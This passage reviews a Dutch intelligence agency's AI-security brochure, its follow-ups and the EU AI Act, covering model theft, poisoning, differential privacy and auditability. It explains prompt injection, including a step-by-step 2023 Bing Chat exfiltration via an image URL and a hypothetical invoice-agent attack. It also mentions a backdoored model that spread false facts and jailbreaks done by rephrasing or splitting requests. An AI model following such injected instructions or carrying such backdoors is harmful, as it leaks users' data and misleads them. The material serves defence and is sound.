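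Brink and colleagues are more sceptical about *gradient obfuscation*, which hides how small changes to an input affect the model's output. Attackers with full knowledge of the model have found ways around it, and others can build a substitute model and develop their attacks on that. Brink and colleagues did not test any defences in practice. They warn that researchers often evaluate defences incorrectly and advise developers to check the claims made for a defence before using it.

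Retests support this warning. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and found that most were over 10 percentage points less robust than reported. Research in 2025 also found that many published defences failed once attackers adapted to them.

Rate limiting restricts how often someone can use the model in a given period. If an attacker needs 100,000 queries to copy a model and the owner allows 1,000 a day per account, copying it takes 100 days with one account but one day with 100 accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic reported used about 24,000 accounts. A limit on the total number of queries across all accounts would stop this but could also shut out ordinary customers.

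Some attacks need few queries anyway. An attacker could copy the simple model in a day by sending 1,000 inputs from a single account. An attacker who has already trained reference models may need just one query to find out whether a photograph was in the training data. So owners can also reduce what each answer reveals. The NCSC suggests giving ordinary users a simple classification instead of a confidence score with many decimal places, and keeping the details for authorised staff. This makes copying and inference harder, though attackers can still learn something from the classifications alone.

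Finally, the AIVD recommends red teaming the model, for example with the five attacks. The team may know a lot or a little about the model beforehand. A team that also knows the defences tests the model more strictly, because a defence that works only while it is secret may not last. The NCSC advises developers to start thinking like attackers at the design stage, and to involve experts in data science and in the field where the model will operate. Organisations without such experts may need outside help, for instance from TNO, whose *Cybersecure AI* lists red teaming among its areas of expertise. Red teaming can show the owner what to repair, but an attacker with more time may succeed where the team failed.

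### Auditability

The AIVD illustrates why developers should be able to check how a model reaches its output by asking whether an image recognition model recognises horses or is misled by an inconspicuous watermark. This could happen if many of the horse pictures came from one photographer who marked all his work. The model might learn to associate the watermark with horses and still do well on test pictures from the same source.

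A developer who suspects this can remove the watermark from pictures of horses and add it to pictures of cars. If the model's answers change with the watermark, the model is relying on it to recognise horses. The test also works on a closed model because it only requires queries, but it is hard to suspect the watermark in the first place.

With a simple model, developers can read the weights or follow the decision tree to see what influences the answer. The NCSC recommends trying such models first and using a neural network only if the task justifies it. For structured data, such as a table of loan applications, a simpler model is often good enough. The AIVD says developers can also trace the reasons for more advanced models' answers "to some extent", and advises them to plan for this before building and training a model.

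That qualification still applies. Research in 2025 and 2026 let developers trace parts of how a large language model reaches an answer, but did not give them a complete and reliable account of its reasons. Khilar's method of finding backdoor triggers in a model's weights, for example, did worse on models trained to resist it. Such tools can reveal a bad reason for an answer but cannot guarantee that a model has no others.

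The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) nevertheless calls interpretability and explainability a "sine qua non", an indispensable condition, in its guidance on AI risks. An organisation that takes this literally would have to avoid many of the most capable models or settle for a partial explanation.

### Defences the brochure omits

The most important omission is *differential privacy*, a way of training that limits what anyone can learn about a single person in the data. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A randomised training method A is differentially private if, for every set M of possible models:

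P(A(D) is in M) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in M)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, including a person's record can make any outcome at most about 11 percent more likely, so an attacker learns very little from the model about whether that record was used. If ε is 8, including the record can make an outcome up to almost 3,000 times as likely, so the guarantee is weak.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by shortening gradients and adding noise, the same method that Hong and colleagues used for gradient shaping. But Hong and colleagues chose their settings to resist poisoning, and some of those settings gave no meaningful privacy. Following the AIVD's advice on gradient shaping therefore doesn't automatically protect personal data. Strong differential privacy can also make a model much less accurate. The NCSC does include differential privacy, but only as a way to anonymise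 data that a system collects from its users to keep learning.

Leaving personal data out is simpler where the task allows it. *AI Data Security* (2025), a set of joint government guidelines, lists data minimisation and anonymisation as measures to consider when collecting and processing data. If developers remove all citizen service numbers before training, the model can't memorise them.

The brochure also does not mention logging queries. The NCSC recommends recording what users send to a model and how often, raising an alert when the pattern is unusual, and having people investigate. Logs could reveal that 100 accounts are sending variations on the same questions, which a per-account rate limit would miss. The NCSC's revised guidance, *Machine learning principles*, keeps this advice and adds a principle on cleaning up inputs while a model is in use.

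The AIVD presents its principles as an addition to general security practice, which already includes logging. This is a reasonable defence, but an ordinary security log may record who used a system but not the questions or the model's answers, so AI and security staff would still need to decide together what to keep. The defence is less convincing for differential privacy, which developers are unlikely to find in a general guide to network security. This is a serious gap for an organisation that trains models on personal data.

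## How was it received, and does it cover today's AI systems?

### A thin public record

There is little public record of how readers received the brochure. There are no known 2023 reports on it from the Dutch IT news outlets Security.NL, Tweakers and AG Connect, and no known specialist reviews. This doesn't show whether the intended readers found it useful, because developers could have discussed it with colleagues in the security department without leaving a public record.

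OWASP, a non-profit known for its guidance on software security, keeps a reading list called *AI Security References*. The list includes recommendations from the German security agency BSI and joint guidelines from the British NCSC and the American agency CISA, but not the Dutch brochure.

A report that TNO wrote for the Ministry of Economic Affairs comes closer to the brochure. In *Verkenning van het raakvlak van cybersecurity en AI* ("Exploration of the interface between cybersecurity and AI"), Brink, Gijsen and colleagues (2024) list nearly the same five attacks as the brochure and also use its examples of a post-it on a road sign and a number-plate reader that ignores criminals' cars. This does not prove that they borrowed from the brochure, since they had already published a similar list in their white paper of February 2023.

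The TNO report improves on the brochure's list in one respect, by grouping inversion with inference instead of with reverse engineering. Both attacks that reveal training data are then in the same class, which removes the overlap that made the AIVD's citizen service number example hard to place.

Brink and colleagues also report that AI security was getting little attention in the Netherlands. The government's January 2024 vision on generative AI mentioned data protection and safe AI as concerns but otherwise left out cybersecurity. Dutch AI initiatives had also paid limited attention to cybersecurity until recently, concentrating first on innovation.

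### The follow-ups on generative AI

In June 2023, four months after the brochure, the AIVD, the RDI and the Dutch NCSC published an expert blog, *AI: Cruciaal moment in de geschiedenis of een hype?* ("AI: crucial moment in history or hype?"). The AIVD and the RDI then produced a second brochure, *Generatieve AI*, dated September 2024 and presented in October, which they call a sequel to the blog and the 2023 brochure. Its last pages include a QR code for the 2023 brochure, so the AIVD was still recommending that text a year and a half after publishing it.

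Generative AI produces new text, images, code or other content. AIVD and RDI argue that it changes cybersecurity so much that existing approaches are inadequate. It lets attackers work faster, tailor each attack to its victim and reach many more victims with limited means. Criminals can now carry out complex attacks that only states could before. The systems also work with less human supervision, which can make their behaviour harder to predict.

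To help organisations sort out these risks, the two organisations introduced the AI Cybersecurity Quadrant. It has two rows, for attack and defence, and two columns, for AI as the target and AI as the tool:

| | Generative AI as the target | Generative AI as the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | Extracting training data, manipulating the system, planting a backdoor | Personalised phishing e-mails, faked voices, malware, searching for weaknesses |
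| **Defence** | Protecting the data, tools, algorithms and infrastructure | Detecting attacks, combining information about threats, responding automatically |

The 2023 brochure covers AI only as a target of attack. Even the malware detector in its opening example, a defensive use of AI, appears as something an attacker can disable. The quadrant also covers attacks that use AI, which an organisation can face even if it has no AI of its own. AIVD and RDI give the example of industrial control systems in critical infrastructure. Attacking these normally takes deep expertise, but a hacker can now ask a language model how they work.

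An organisation may also need to consider several parts of the quadrant for one system. AIVD and RDI expect that defenders will have to use generative AI because attackers are using it. However, if a company lets such a system block network traffic automatically, an attacker who manipulates it could make it block legitimate customers or let malware through, so the company also has to protect the system itself.

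Brink and colleagues used the same four categories as the AIVD and the RDI's quadrant in their TNO report, also dated September 2024. They based the categories on a classification by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The sequel gives developers less specific guidance than the brochure does. It explains inversion attacks, mentions backdoors and manipulated training data, and warns that such attacks are very hard to detect. It states that an organisation can almost never be completely sure of a model's integrity, because much of the supply chain is outside its control and suppliers disclose little. But it does not explain adversarial training, rate limiting or any comparable technique. The AIVD and the RDI announced separate factsheets with more detail. They also urged organisations to use the quadrant in their risk analysis and to update that analysis regularly.

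The sequel did get press coverage in Computable, a Dutch trade publication, which reported on the presentation of the quadrant and described it as a practical aid for recognising threats and possible protection. The article does not mention the 2023 brochure, but it quotes the head of the RDI, Angeline van Dijk, on the inspectorate's plans for an AI laboratory where staff would examine how algorithms work and how to build security into them.

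### The threat analysis of December 2024

The AIVD returned to the subject in 2024 with the military intelligence service MIVD and the NCTV, the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security. Their publication, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Heightened threats in a world full of artificial intelligence"), is mainly about states, criminals and terrorists who use AI, but some of it is relevant to the attacks the brochure describes.

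The three organisations warn that someone could sabotage a self-driving car with changes too small to notice, making it drive through a red light. They did not consider AI a substantial threat to physical safety in the Netherlands at the time, because most AI applications were digital and had little physical contact with people. Brink and colleagues had reached a similar view of attacks on AI a few months earlier. Fooling face recognition was possible but proving difficult outside the laboratory, and there were still few examples of real attacks disrupting an AI system.

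In July 2023, researchers provided a more relevant example for companies that download models. They altered an existing open-source language model so that it gave false information on chosen subjects but otherwise worked normally. For example, it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The researchers wanted to show that companies and users shouldn't trust ready-made models blindly, and their experiment supports the brochure's warning about such models.

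The AIVD, MIVD and NCTV take a broader view of theft than the brochure does. They expect the great powers to use every opportunity to acquire AI knowledge and deny it to others, through investments, takeovers and mergers as well as espionage, sabotage and theft. The brochure only explains model theft that works by sending a model many queries. Rate limiting can hinder that method, but it doesn't prevent a foreign state from buying the company that made the model.

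The analysis is also more pessimistic than the brochure about how well models can be audited. The AIVD and its partners wrote that it is practically impossible to determine which parts of a large model contribute most to a prediction, and called this lack of understanding a major and possibly dangerous shortcoming of modern language models.

### Prompt injection

The brochure does not mention generative AI. Its examples of useful applications are image recognition, speech technology and cybersecurity, and most of the attacks it describes are on models that classify something. This is understandable, since few organisations had built anything on a large language model when the brochure came out in February 2023. The five attacks still apply to language models, as the experiments with poisoned documents and memorised text show. But language models also have another weakness that the brochure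 does not name.

In *prompt injection*, an attacker gives a language model instructions that make it do something its owner or user did not want. The attacker can type the instructions into the chatbot (direct injection) or put them in a web page, e-mail or document that the model later reads while doing a task for someone else (indirect injection).

The attack works because a language model receives everything as text. If a user asks it to summarise a web page, the request and the page enter the model together. Developers can mark where the page begins and train the model not to obey anything in it, but the model can still get this wrong. Ordinary software separates instructions from data more firmly. For example, a program that counts the words on a page will count "delete all files" without deleting anything.

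Brink and colleagues describe a case from 2023 involving Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read other web pages that the user had open if the user gave permission. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker hid instructions on a web page.
2. A user opened the page and let Bing Chat read it.
3. The instructions told the model to pass on sensitive information, such as the user's name, address and bank details.
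4. The model put this information into the web address of an image in its answer.
5. The browser tried to load the image and thereby sent the information to the attacker.

The user noticed nothing. Microsoft has since taken measures, including stricter rules on where the page can load content from. These rules block the last step, so they help even if the model still follows the hidden instructions.

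Prompt injection could fit the AIVD's definition of an input attack, the brochure's second class, because the attacker manipulates the input to make the system work incorrectly and doesn't change the model. The post-it on the road sign resembles indirect injection, since the attacker leaves something in the car's surroundings and never touches the car.

Despite their resemblance, evasion attacks and prompt injection work differently. An evasion attack exploits errors in how a model recognises things, whereas prompt injection may use a clear sentence that the model processes correctly but follows even though it comes from the wrong person. The results also differ, because a fooled classifier can only give a wrong answer from a fixed list, while a language model may carry out whatever task the attacker describes.

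Feature squeezing can smooth away noise in an image, but no similar treatment reliably removes an instruction from an e-mail while leaving the rest intact. Adversarial training is possible, but the developer can no longer define the attacker's possible changes as, say, a 3 percent difference in brightness, because the attacker can write any text. Filters for suspicious wording have the same problem. AIVD, MIVD and NCTV note that attackers have got around the safety measures of language models by rephrasing their requests or splitting them into steps. Rate limiting is of little use if an attack needs only one e-mail.

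Specialists now usually treat evasion and prompt injection separately. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a guide to AI threats and countermeasures, has a chapter on each, and the prompt injection chapter has its own countermeasures, such as keeping untrusted input apart from instructions. At least eight of the 13 hacking exercises on OWASP's reading list involve prompt injection. Brink and colleagues also added direct and indirect prompt injection to their five attacks as further weaknesses of generative AI.

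The AIVD and the RDI did not use the term in their sequel, published in the same month as the TNO report. They refer only to attempts to manipulate AI in an improper way, so a developer who reads both of the AIVD's brochures gets no explanation of the attack. The AIVD suggests the five attacks as examples for red teaming, and a team that treats them as a complete list could test a chatbot thoroughly in other ways without checking whether it follows instructions in an e-mail.

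### Agents and connected systems

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and can use tools, for example to search files, run code or send e-mails. Prompt injection can make an agent take a harmful action as well as give a bad answer. Suppose a company lets an agent read incoming invoices and prepare payments. A fraudster could hide an instruction in an invoice to replace the supplier's bank account number with his own. He would not need access to the company's network, its training data or the model.

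Brink and colleagues distinguish between leaks of training data and leaks from systems connected to the AI. The brochure covers only leaks of training data. Using differential privacy or removing citizen service numbers before training would not protect a customer database that an agent can search while it works. To protect the database, its owner has to restrict which records the agent can open.

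The text users type can also leak. According to the AIVD, MIVD and NCTV, providers of generative AI store their users' questions and information online, and a hack or a fault can expose this data. In early 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let users see the titles of other people's chats. Apple, Samsung and other companies restricted such tools because they feared leaks.

The sequel offers some help with agents, although it does not use that word as a general term. The AIVD and the RDI discuss systems that split an assignment into smaller tasks, and name SWE-agent, a programming system, as an early example. People often cannot fully trace or reproduce how such a system divided its work. Systems that also handle many kinds of task are more likely to behave unexpectedly. The AIVD and the RDI therefore advise organisations to consider carefully what "mandate" they give an AI system, meaning what they use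 it for and what they allow it to do.

This is probably the most useful advice on agents in either brochure, because it does not depend on detecting the attack. In the invoice example, the company could let the agent prepare payments but require an employee to approve any change of account number. The instruction might still fool the agent, but the fraudster would be paid only if the employee missed the change too. The sequel does not give this much detail and leaves each organisation to work out suitable limits.

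The software around a model is another weak point. In December 2022, two months before the brochure, the makers of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning toolkit, found that an attacker had uploaded a malicious package with the same name as one of its components. Brink and colleagues report that users who installed it, thinking it was the official version, sent system information and configuration files to the attacker. The package was downloaded 3,000 times before it was removed. The AIVD's general advice to use trusted suppliers applies here, but the spot checks it suggests are for data and models and would not have caught the malicious package.

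### The British revision and the AI Act

The British NCSC, whose 2022 principles helped shape the brochure, revised them in May 2024 to account for language models. British developers can therefore find the older and newer risks in one place, while Dutch developers have to combine two brochures and look elsewhere for prompt injection.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets legal requirements where the brochure only gives advice. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, their security measures must address several kinds of attack, most of which match the brochure's classes:

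| Article 15 of the AI Act | Closest class in the brochure |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Poisoning |
| Model poisoning, through pre-trained components | Poisoning, backdoor |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Input (evasion) |
| Confidentiality attacks | Reverse engineering and inversion, inference |
| Model flaws | None |

A developer who has worked through the brochure will therefore recognise most of the list in Article 15. Like the brochure, Article 15 does not name prompt injection. It describes evasion as inputs designed to make a model "make a mistake", which a regulator could interpret broadly enough to include hidden instructions.

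The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as lifts, they now apply from 2 August 2028. Article 15 will still not cover many systems. Brink and colleagues point out that the Act treats spam filters, the brochure's example of a poisoning target, as low-risk.

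Rules for AI agents are less settled. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) warns that agents' greater autonomy and links to data can lead to unwanted actions or to errors with larger effects. It wants new control measures developed alongside the technology and has called on the new Dutch cabinet to invest in frameworks and tools. It adds that smaller organisations are often less open about their use of AI because they have little capacity left to set up proper controls.
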